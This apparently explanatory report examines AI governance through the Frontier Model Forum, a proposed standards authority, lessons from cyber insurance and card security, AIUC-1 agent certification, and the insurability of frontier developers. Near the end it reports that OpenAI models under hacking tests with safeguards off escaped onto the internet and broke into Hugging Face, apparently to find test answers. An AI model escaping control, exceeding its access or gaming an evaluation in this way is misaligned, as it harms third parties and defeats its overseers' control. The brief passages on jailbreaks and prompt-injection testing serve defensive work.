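Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The news list on the forum's website shows no later admissions up to mid-2026, which leaves six members, all American.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page says that to join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must also have a record of work on safety, including a public acknowledgment that these models carry risks, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's mission. The Forum's *Our mission* describes that mission as mainly managing severe risks to public safety, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

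The Forum's most concrete achievement is an agreement to share information, which its members signed in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what it covers:

- Weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.
- Attempts to steal or tamper with models.
- Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon.

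In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged information of these kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and used it to improve their safeguards. The Forum had also written guidance and built test sets for requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum did not say how many weaknesses members reported or fixed, so outsiders can't judge how much difference the exchange made. It has also published technical reports on developers' safety policies, and its AI Safety Fund pays for outside research.

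Self-interest can explain most of this. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, and a company gives up very little by sharing it. The Forum also serves a commercial purpose that would be worthwhile to these companies even if it made nobody safer. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to exchange information about Chinese competitors that extract results from their models to gain an edge.

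The agreement is voluntary, and the Frontier Model Forum has announced no inspections, grades or fines. In May 2026 its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argued that sharing information and reporting incidents serve different purposes, and that confusing them could produce a system that does neither well. The distinction is sensible, since a company will probably tell its peers things it would hesitate to tell a regulator. But private exchanges don't help the public learn which company had a serious failure.

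Like early Responsible Care, the Forum has members who share a reputation and decide for themselves how much safety work to do, and it doesn't have outsiders check that work. But the Forum has six members instead of about 180, so each keeps a much larger share of what the industry gains from a precaution, and free riding should be less of a problem. The Forum also doesn't put a safety mark on its members' products, so membership does less to make a careless company look safe. However, it says it seeks companies with "a proven commitment to AI safety", and a member facing a lawsuit might cite that description in its defense.

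King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required both members and non-members to report their chemical releases. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. This is currently true of AI, because there is no comparable public record of each developer's accidents and near misses.

### A proposed standards authority

Three of the Forum's members want a stronger body. OpenAI said on September 15, 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. It is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan's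 *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the plan is for it to write standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and to certify outside auditors. The companies have not said how it would enforce any of this.

Their model is FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the business, but only because federal law requires most of them to join and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Without such a law, an AI developer could decline to join.

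The three companies originally wanted federal oversight too. The plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. The White House then told the three to agree on standards first. Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations. Some people in the industry fear that the new authority would shut competitors out, and one person who had worked on Forum projects doubted that another organization would solve much. Meta belongs to the Forum, so the members disagree about whether they should have a supervisor.

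Developers may have to hire auditors before the authority exists. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If each developer picks its own auditor, and the auditor mainly reviews written procedures, the arrangement will look a lot like Responsible Care after 2005.

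## Cyber insurance and payment card security

Unlike the chemical makers' trade association, which lost no money when a member kept polluting, a cyber insurer loses money when a policyholder's security fails. It covers losses from hacking, such as lawsuits and interrupted business. Cyber insurers therefore had a good reason to make their customers more secure, but they struggled to do so for about two decades. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard acted more directly by making a security standard a condition of accepting their cards.

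### What cyber insurers hoped to do

In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people when somebody had stolen their personal information. Many of those people sued, and insurers began selling coverage for the lawsuits. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 study in which companies spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs after a breach, but only $170,000 on notifying people.

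The federal government hoped that insurers would also prevent breaches. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market. They expected insurers to learn from claims which precautions worked, and then to reward those precautions with lower premiums. Insurers could also revise their policies every year, while a new regulation might take many years. Woods and Moore, in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, write that insurers could assess a company's security, tell it which precautions to take, and help it after an attack.

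Cyber insurers had little data to learn from. Most disclosure laws covered only stolen personal information, so companies could keep quiet about other attacks, and usually did. Even now, *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) reports that 71 percent of security leaders in one survey said they might not report a breach. Hackers also change their methods when companies improve their defenses, which makes old claims a poor guide to new ones. Boiler insurers never had this problem, because the causes of boiler explosions don't change in response to safety measures.

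Insurers also found it hard to tell a secure company from an insecure one. They relied on long questionnaires, which asked, for example, whether a company used multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. A company could truthfully answer yes even if it had forgotten to turn MFA on for some old accounts. Adriko and Nurse (2024), in *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?*, found that insurers' application forms put too little emphasis on recognized good practice, especially in management procedures and recovery after an attack. A thorough technical inspection would have revealed more, but brokers and customers wanted a quick application, and an insurer that insisted on inspections could lose them to a competitor.

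Most insurers therefore set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. This was a reasonable way to predict claims. In a study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, revenue was the best predictor of whether a company would make a claim. But setting premiums this way gave companies almost no reason to improve their security.

Suppose two retailers have the same revenue, and a precaution costing $30,000 a year would cut either one's expected claims from $100,000 to $40,000. Only one retailer takes it. Their expected claims then average $70,000, and the insurer charges each of them that amount (leaving out its expenses and profit). Including the precaution, the careful retailer pays $100,000, which is $30,000 more than the other. In the adoption condition, the precaution still costs $30,000, but the insurance saving (V) is zero and insurance has removed most of the loss the retailer would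 have borne (s).

### Ransomware and stricter insurers

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In 2019 and 2020, insurers faced an unexpected surge of ransomware claims and doubled or tripled many policyholders' premiums, according to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*.

Trout places the worst losses in 2020 and 2021 and mainly blames the pandemic, which moved employees onto poorly protected home networks and gave criminals new ways to frighten people. On this account, insurers failed to foresee a pandemic rather than misjudging hackers. The pandemic may explain much of the surge, but it can't explain losses in 2019.

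Trout's claim that the insurers stayed profitable is better supported. Insurers usually aim to pay out 40 to 60 percent of their premiums in claims. In 2017, the year of the destructive NotPetya attack, they paid out only 32.4 percent. Premiums and losses have since returned to about their pre-pandemic levels. Trout takes this as evidence that insurers price cyber risk well overall, but by Trout's own standard, a payout below 40 percent suggests that they were charging too much. Insurers also limited their potential losses, covering only about $3 billion of the roughly $10 billion that NotPetya cost worldwide.

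After the ransomware losses, insurers became stricter and agreed on some precautions to require of customers, including MFA and endpoint detection (software that monitors laptops and servers for signs of an attack). Trout reports that insurers also began working with technology start-ups and cloud companies to scan policyholders' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of relying on a yearly form. A scan from outside can find an unprotected web server, but it can't detect most of what happens inside a company's network.

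Making a precaution compulsory can work even when an insurer can't price each customer separately. If the insurer in the example refuses to cover any retailer without the $30,000 precaution, each retailer's expected claims are $40,000. Each then pays $70,000 for the premium and the precaution together, so the careful retailer saves $30,000 and the careless one pays no more than before. The insurer only has to know that the precaution works and check that both retailers have it.

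### Which precautions reduce claims

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), by Woods and Seymour, is the best summary of what works. It reviews 18 studies of real organizations, 11 from industry and seven from universities. Woods and Seymour have both worked with the cyber insurer Coalition, which produced one of the studies.

The most effective step was to give attackers fewer ways in, such as by closing unused network connections and switching off unneeded features. In a study by the insurance broker Marsh, organizations that "hardened" their systems in this way were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. No other precaution in the study was associated with a reduction of more than 2.92 times. Installing security updates quickly was the second most effective step across the studies. Coalition found that customers who used software its maker no longer updated were 3.69 times more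 likely to make a claim.

Microsoft found that MFA, the precaution most closely associated with cyber insurers, cut the risk of an account break-in by 99 percent. Yet of the 11 precautions in Marsh's study, MFA had the smallest effect on claims. One likely reason is that a hacker can get in through a single account that lacks it. Marsh's customers may also face more skilled attackers than the average email user does.

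Marsh's figures also need some caution. Taylor Fry's *Effective cyber hygiene* explains that they come from matching organizations' own questionnaire answers to a year of claims and other reported incidents. That method can't separate the effect of a precaution from the effect of being a careful organization, although Marsh McLennan (2023), the broker's parent company, presented the figures as a direct link between precautions and lower risk. The problem is visible in another study in the review, where 69 percent of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81 percent of those without it. MFA doesn't help anyone recover locked files, so the organizations that had it were probably better prepared in other ways, such as keeping good backups.

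Woods and Seymour conclude that how well a company carries out a precaution matters more than whether it has one, and that rules requiring particular precautions are therefore unlikely to reduce risk. Marsh similarly reported in 2025 that endpoint detection works best when a company installs it on nearly all its machines, according to Insurance Portal's *Cyber security controls to implement to respond quickly to attacks*. Woods and Seymour's conclusion about rules seems too strong, because a rule can also cover how well a company carries out a precaution, as when an insurer requires MFA on every account and checks for gaps.

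None of this shows that buying insurance makes a company safer. Pain and Romanosky credit insurers with improving their customers' basic security, but concede that insurers have not yet lived up to their potential to keep improving it. Their report comes from the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies, so the concession is more credible than the praise. They also find that many customers don't use the security services that come with their policies, partly because they fear the insurer will use what it learns to raise their premiums. Nobody seems to have published a good test, which would compare insured companies with similar uninsured ones. A simpler comparison would overstate the benefit of insurance, because insurers turn away applicants with poor security.

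### Lawyers who keep findings off paper

After an attack, a company needs to find out how the hackers got in. Cyber insurers often supply a lawyer, known as a breach coach, who manages the response and hires the technical investigators. When a lawyer hires them, the company has a better chance of keeping their findings confidential if customers sue.

For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed 69 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others about this arrangement. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases. Many lawyers had become more cautious after court rulings in 2020, including one against the bank Capital One, left them unsure whether they could keep such reports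 secret.

Lawyers were especially wary of written advice. One described asking investigators to leave their nine ideas for improving a client's security out of the report. If the client adopted only three and hackers later exploited a weakness that one of the others would have addressed, the list would help anyone suing the client. One investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want a report to call a server vulnerable.

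This makes it harder for the company to fix its network and for insurers to learn which precautions work. Insurers almost never received written findings from the investigations they covered, and one broker said that lawyers would show them slides but not let them take photographs. Insurers therefore lost much of the information they needed, partly because of lawyers they had chosen themselves. Interviews can't establish how common each practice is, but Schwarcz and colleagues spoke to lawyers at 70 percent of the law firms that worked with more than two major cyber insurers.

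An insurer can profit from this secrecy. Suppose a company has a 10 percent chance of a breach that would cost its customers $20 million, and courts would make the company pay half of that. Its insurer expects to pay $1 million.

| Measure | Cost | Effect | Insurer's expected saving | Reduction in expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep damaging findings off paper | $100,000 | Halves what courts award | $500,000 | None |
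| Repair the network | $400,000 | Halves the chance of a breach | $500,000 | $1 million |

The insurer gains $400,000 from the lawyers but only $100,000 from the repair. In the adoption condition, the lawyers lower s, the share of the loss that the company bears, while the repair lowers the probability of the accident.

The problem should be smaller when a policy covers the customer's own losses. If ransomware closes a factory for a week, the insurer owes for the lost production whatever the lawyers do, so it has more to gain from preventing the next attack. But Schwarcz and colleagues found that insurers kept involving lawyers early even in ransomware cases, where lawsuits were less common. They propose keeping investigators' work confidential whether or not a lawyer hired them, while requiring companies to disclose specific technical evidence about the attack. Companies could then write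 down what went wrong without hiding the facts from outsiders.

### A standard that card networks can enforce

In 2004 Visa, Mastercard and other card companies combined their security rules into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). It requires businesses, for example, to encrypt card numbers sent over public networks and to limit which employees can see them. A shop's contract with the bank that handles its card payments requires the shop to follow the standard, and the bank has a contract with the card networks.

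The card networks can fine a shop's bank, which usually passes the fine on to the shop. Commonly reported fines range from $5,000 to $100,000 a month. After a breach, the shop's contract may also make it help pay for fraud and replacement cards, which would otherwise fall on the banks that issued the cards. As a last resort, the networks can stop the shop from accepting cards, which few retailers could survive. A shop can't easily do without Visa, whereas a company that dislikes its cyber insurer's demands can find another insurer or go without.

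Even so, many companies let their compliance lapse. Verizon, which sells PCI assessments, has published the share of organizations that still met every requirement when it checked them between yearly assessments. The share rose from about 11 percent in the early 2010s to 55 percent in 2016, fell to 28 percent in 2019 and rose to 43 percent in 2020. These figures show that passing a yearly assessment was much easier than staying compliant all year. Missing one requirement out of hundreds counted as a failure, so organizations that failed may still have followed most of the standard.

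The retailer Target passed its payment card security assessment in September 2013. That November, hackers entered its network with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor, then stole about 40 million card numbers. The breach cost Target $292 million, of which it expected to recover about $90 million from insurance. Visa had said in 2009 that no breached company had ever been found compliant at the time of its breach. That may be true, since a company can fall out of compliance the day after its assessment, but it also means that anyone relying on the certificate can't be sure the company is still compliant.

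The standard also shares a weakness with Gujarat's old audit system, because large retailers generally choose and pay their own assessors. Many small shops just assess themselves by questionnaire.

The card networks have one clear advantage over insurers in that they can insist on finding out what happened. After Target's data breach, they required an independent investigation, according to Schwarcz and colleagues, while a separate one served the company's lawyers. A court let Target keep the lawyers' report confidential, but the networks still got their own.

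Cloud companies and app stores could impose safety rules on AI companies in a similar way, because many AI products can't reach customers without a cloud provider or an app store. But the largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also develop AI models or own stakes in companies that do, so they would often be enforcing the rules against themselves or their investments.

### Whether AI insurers will do better

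Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat the failures of cyber insurers. Companies don't have to report most AI accidents, and even a victim may not know that AI was involved, for instance when a hacker used it to write malware. So insurers would have too little data on past losses to set premiums.

Trout replies that every new risk starts without a record of losses, and again points out that AI systems are cheap to test. This is a good answer for small, frequent errors. Suppose an insurer runs 10,000 test conversations with a shop's chatbot, and the chatbot grants 20 improper refunds averaging $200. If real customers behave like the testers, a million conversations would produce about 2,000 improper refunds, costing about $400,000. The insurer can set a premium without waiting for claims, and repeat the test whenever the shop changes the chatbot.

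Insurers learn much less from testing about rare disasters. If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, or 300 failures in a million conversations. If each failure costs $200, the total is at most about $60,000, which an insurer can easily afford. But the same test result is hardly reassuring if one failure could help somebody make a biological weapon. Testing also covers only the attacks that testers think of. Trout expects deliberate attackers to matter less for AI insurance than for cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many AI accidents will be simple malfunctions, but they add that the technology changes so fast that even records of accidental failures will soon be out of date.

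Schwarcz and Wolff also expect AI insurers to charge by revenue and industry, as cyber insurers did, because few insurers employ people who can examine an AI system properly. A developer that spent more on safety would then get no discount. Trout concedes that this would waste one of an insurer's best tools, but argues that crude premiums still discourage excess activity. A company that sells more AI products would pay more for insurance, so it would have some reason to expand more slowly.

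The logic is sound, but the effect is probably small. Trout puts typical cyber premiums at 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the maximum payout, so $100 million of cover costs $50,000 to $500,000 a year. Even at the 6 to 10 percent that insurers suggested to Trout for AI catastrophes, $500 million of cover would cost $30 million to $50 million. A leading developer that spends billions on computing would hardly slow down to save that much. A premium based on revenue also wouldn't reflect the risk from dangerous models that the developer uses only internally, which bring in no revenue. And a developer can go without insurance unless the law or a customer requires it.

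Trout's stronger reply is that insurers can refuse to cover a company that lacks basic safeguards. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) also credits nervous insurers with helping to make MFA standard. For AI, Trout suggests requiring protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI system reads. Schwarcz and Wolff object that nobody agrees on which AI safeguards work best. Their objection is serious for frontier models but less so for a company that uses an AI agent, because an insurer can test whether the agent obeys hidden instructions before and after the company adds a safeguard. But cyber insurers needed many years and a wave of ransomware to agree on MFA, which then ranked last in Marsh's study.

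Trout largely accepts the criticism about lawyers, and better testing won't make hiding evidence less profitable. Trout proposes that the law require more disclosure and make clear who must pay for which accidents. Trout cites as a precedent the American laws of the 1910s that made employers responsible for workplace injuries. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, although better technology also contributed.

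The two sides also largely agree about catastrophes. Many companies rely on the same few AI models, so one fault could produce claims from thousands of policyholders. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to exclude or cap such losses, and Trout agrees that they will unless the law intervenes. Insurers are already withdrawing coverage for ordinary AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies.

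Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require AI companies to report accidents and test their systems. Trout wants insurers to play a much larger part but also supports mandatory disclosure. Both sides welcome SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for large AI developers. Insurers would benefit from such laws because they could learn about accidents at companies they don't cover. In cybersecurity, Congress didn't order broad reporting of attacks on critical infrastructure until 2022, twenty years after California's first data breach law.

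## Insurance and certification for AI agents

Insurers dealt with hacking by removing it from ordinary business policies and selling separate cyber policies. They have started to do the same with AI. Until recently most policies didn't mention AI, so insurers generally had to pay when an AI system caused a kind of loss that the policy covered. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, *Arising Out of AI?*, 2026). Rosanes writes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from policies that were never designed to cover them.

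Silent cover doesn't encourage restraint. A shop that lets its agent refund any amount pays the same premium as a shop that caps refunds at $50, because the insurer hasn't asked either one about refund limits. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also cites evidence that insurers are too relaxed. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but in another, only one in five businesses said they had mature rules for autonomous agents.

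### How insurers exclude AI

The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, writes standard clauses that many American insurers use in their policies. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI (Jergler, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. A narrower one removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injuries and damage from a company's products or finished work. The definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning model that can produce text, images, audio, video or code.

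According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from coverage. An insurer that gets permission might not use it. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to apply its exclusion.

W.R. Berkley proposed much wider wording that would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Suppose a customer slips on a wet floor and sues the shop, alleging among other things that its AI scheduling software had sent the cleaner home. The insurer could refuse to pay even if the software had nothing to do with the fall.

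Some insurers limit AI cover without removing it. Beazley and QBE reportedly cap AI-related payouts at about 10 percent of a cyber policy's total, according to AgentInsured's *Future Proof The Authority Stack*. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers also narrow cover in less visible ways, such as new definitions or application questions.

A chart that CSIS reproduces from the Geneva Association compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count makes the gap in coverage look larger than it is, because a company needs only one policy to cover each risk. Employment policies, for instance, still cover discrimination by AI hiring tools, and nobody would expect them to pay for a patent dispute. The number of risks that no policy covers would be a more useful figure.

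In October 2026 John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", and said there had been very few claims so far (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026). Marsh makes money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in keeping cover broad, but the problem is real. If an accountant gives bad tax advice after consulting a chatbot, the accountant and the insurer could argue for years about whether AI caused the loss.

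According to CSIS, the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey predict that fears of uninsurable AI will prove overblown or groundless. They note that insurers are already paying some AI claims under ordinary policies, and they expect specialist cover to follow, as it did for hacking.

An exclusion gives a company a reason to restrain its agents. With silent cover, the company bears only a small share of the loss its agent causes (s in the adoption condition), whereas with an exclusion it must pay all of the damages, up to what it owns. It may respond by limiting the agent or not using one at all. But an insurer that simply refuses cover doesn't tell the company which precautions would help, and if the company is small, the people its agent harms may never receive full compensation.

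### Policies written for AI

Several companies now sell some of the cover that the exclusions remove. The table draws on CSIS and, for Cowbell, on Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026).

| Seller | What the policy covers | Reported maximum per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | An AI system performing worse than an agreed target | Not stated |
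| Armilla | Poor performance, false output and regulatory violations | $25 million |
| AIUC | Harm caused by agents that meet its own standard | $50 million |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | Not stated |
| Cowbell | "AI Incidents", such as an agent exceeding its authority | Not stated |

Hartford Steam Boiler also offers an AI insurance policy. Insurers mostly keep their prices private. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more to have generative AI explicitly covered.

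Cowbell's policy, available from January 1, 2027, can pay for lawsuits as well as money that an agent sends to a fraudster, usage charges that build up when an agent gets stuck in a loop, and the cost of correcting false output.

Insurers are warier of companies that use another company's model. AXA XL's AI cover, introduced in October 2024, applies to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not to companies that use a service such as ChatGPT. An underwriter can ask how a customer trained and tested its own model, but a customer that uses OpenAI's usually can't answer such questions.

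### What AIUC-1 requires

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, makes the most direct connection between insurance and restraint. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic (Goldman, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, 2025). Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements, according to Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (2026). They cover security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. AIUC updates the standard every quarter.

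A company that wants a certificate first works with AIUC to fix gaps in its policies and technology. AIUC then tests the company's agent with thousands of hostile prompts based on real failures. Finally, an outside auditor reviews the evidence. Schellman was the first auditor AIUC accredited, and Sensiba has since received provisional accreditation. The audit is annual, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter.

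The tests and audits push a company to adopt several restraints:

- Limits on the agent's use of other software, so that it doesn't, for instance, issue a refund it has no authority to make.
- Defenses against prompt injection.
- Controls that stop the agent from leaking private data.
- Filters that block harmful output.
- Checks on hallucinations, which are false statements that the agent presents as fact.
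- Access for an outside auditor to the agent's code, settings and logs.

AIUC-1 certifies agents, so it leaves out most of the restraints that matter for frontier developers. It does not slow the training of stronger models, delay their release or specify how a developer should protect its model weights. It may also be weaker where the harm falls on outsiders. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that some safety and society requirements depend on judgment, and that a company can satisfy them with documents alone.

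In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became the first company to get insurance based on an AIUC-1 certificate. Its customers use its platform to run more than three million voice agents for tasks such as customer support, sales and scheduling. The certification tested its system with more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, and the policy covers what the agents do for those customers. ElevenLabs presented the certificate and the insurance as helping companies deploy its agents with confidence. This suggests that ElevenLabs benefits mainly through extra sales (V in the adoption condition), since large companies often refuse to buy from suppliers that can't prove they are insured.

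### Whether certification makes agents safer

Nobody appears to have published claims data for certified agents, or an independent study comparing them with similar uncertified ones. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, said ElevenLabs was the first company to prove that the approach "works at scale". The sale of insurance to ElevenLabs shows that insurers will accept the certificate, but not that certified agents cause less harm.

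AIUC's certification should bring some benefit. AIUC tests what an agent does, whereas auditors of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program mainly checked for procedures. Its quarterly tests should also catch some of the decline that can occur between annual assessments, which weakened payment card security. But the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results.

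The number of tests is small compared with the number of agents. An agent that passed all 5,000 simulations could still have a true failure rate as high as about six in 10,000 under the same conditions. If each of ElevenLabs' three million agents had one conversation a day, that rate would produce 1,800 failures a day. The real number should be much lower because few customers attack an agent as hard as the testers do, but the tests can't show how much lower.

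The company seeking certification also decides what AIUC examines. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so a bank could get certification for an agent that answers questions about opening hours and leave out the one that moves money. A buyer who saw only the certification mark might assume it covered both.

Even good claims data would be hard to interpret, because careful companies are more likely to volunteer for certification. AIUC could avoid this problem by offering early certification to a random half of its applicants and comparing their accidents with those of the companies still waiting. Insurers could also use the results to stop giving better terms for requirements that make no difference.

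### An insurer that writes and applies the standard

AIUC writes the standard, helps applicants meet it, tests their agents, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. Kvist told Goldman that AI needs independent testers, because "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing". But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tests cars whether or not the carmaker agrees, whereas a company applies to AIUC voluntarily, chooses which agent is tested and picks its own auditor.

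Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. An auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be quick and lenient. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, which makes it harder for a lenient auditor to hide a dangerous agent. But AIUC may have spent weeks helping the company fix that agent, and it would lose an insurance customer if it failed the agent.

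AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money if a certified agent caused damage. This is an advantage over an auditor that earns its fee either way, but its size depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear. Kvist says "leading insurers" provide the cover, so other companies may pay most of a claim. If AIUC mainly earns fees and commissions, a $10 million claim would damage its reputation and future sales without costing it $10 million. AIUC could strengthen its case by publishing its share of each loss.

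An older standard, ISO/IEC 42001, separates these jobs better, because the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish it while independent accredited bodies issue the certificates. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were both certified by early 2025, before AIUC launched. The standard appears to have spread further than AIUC-1 among large AI companies, though there seems to be no reliable public count of either certificate.

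ISO/IEC 42001 is much less specific. It covers how a company manages AI, such as who is responsible for assessing risks, and does not certify how a particular agent behaves. A company could have an excellent system for managing AI and still run an agent that obeys hidden instructions. Schellman, which sells audits for both standards, says leading AI companies are adopting the two together.

### Why insurers fear a faulty model more than a faulty agent

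Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance a year of an agent error that costs $1 million. It expects ten claims a year, or $10 million in losses. If it charges each company $20,000 a year, it collects $20 million, and claims would exceed that amount less than once every 500 years on average.

Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same model, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that a fault in it costs every one of them $1 million at once. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but if the fault occurs, the insurer owes $1 billion, which is 50 years of premiums.

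| | Separate agent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Premiums per year | $20 million | $20 million |
| Typical loss in a bad year | $15 million to $20 million | $1 billion |

AI agent deployments are concentrated enough that a fault in one provider's model could affect many insured firms at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three model providers account for more than 80 percent of deployments, so at least one of them must account for more than a quarter. An insurer can't solve this problem by covering more industries, because a bank, a hospital and a law firm may all use the same model.

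*Underwriting the Agent Economy* advises insurers to exclude losses from failures at a company's model provider for now. Chubb already covers some isolated AI incidents but excludes those that could affect many customers at once, according to AgentInsured. This exclusion makes sense for the insurer, but a deployer can meet every AIUC-1 requirement and still have no cover for a fault in the model it rents. The deployer can keep a second model ready or let employees take over, but only the developer can fix the model.

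Insurers also struggle to predict how much a single failure will cost. CSIS notes that false AI output cost Air Canada only 812 Canadian dollars in one case, while a defamation claim against Google over its AI search summaries is for $110 million. CSIS also says generative AI fails three of the nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. Its two lists of the failed tests differ, but both include the size of the largest possible loss and insurers' inability to see what their customers are doing.

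### What OpenAI and Anthropic can insure

Frontier developers are the hardest AI companies to insure because a fault in one of their models could cause losses for many customers at once. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged it, said insurers did not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide models. They could afford a large loss at one company, but not a mistake that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

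Anthropic has had the same difficulty. Its insurance did not cover all of the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle a copyright lawsuit, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The company filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026 (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). It warned investors that its current policies might not be enough for a catastrophe and that perhaps no single insurer could cover one, according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026).

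Existing policies would probably not pay for the worst disasters. Trout thinks they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payout for each underlying mistake, however many people sue over it.

CSIS says OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered insuring themselves through captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. Anthropic has also reportedly considered using investors' money to pay future settlements. Either approach would set money aside for victims, but neither would bring in an outside party that could demand safer behavior.

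Developers also leave much of the risk with their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what that customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a company pays OpenAI $200,000 a year and a faulty model costs it $5 million, it can recover at most 4 percent of the loss under those terms. Copyright claims are an exception, because OpenAI, Anthropic and several other providers promise to cover them. Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given some uncapped indemnities, which leave it with a much larger share of the loss.

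A contract can't limit claims by people who never signed it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their safeguards switched off when the models escaped onto the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to find the test answers. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked for a full record of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing power for community defenses. CSIS reports that OpenAI had not agreed.

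### A $20 billion liability

Trout asked in 2025 whether frontier developers could pay an unexpected $20 billion in damages. Trout chose that figure because it seems to be about the most that any company can insure commercially across all its policies, not as a forecast of what an AI disaster would cost.

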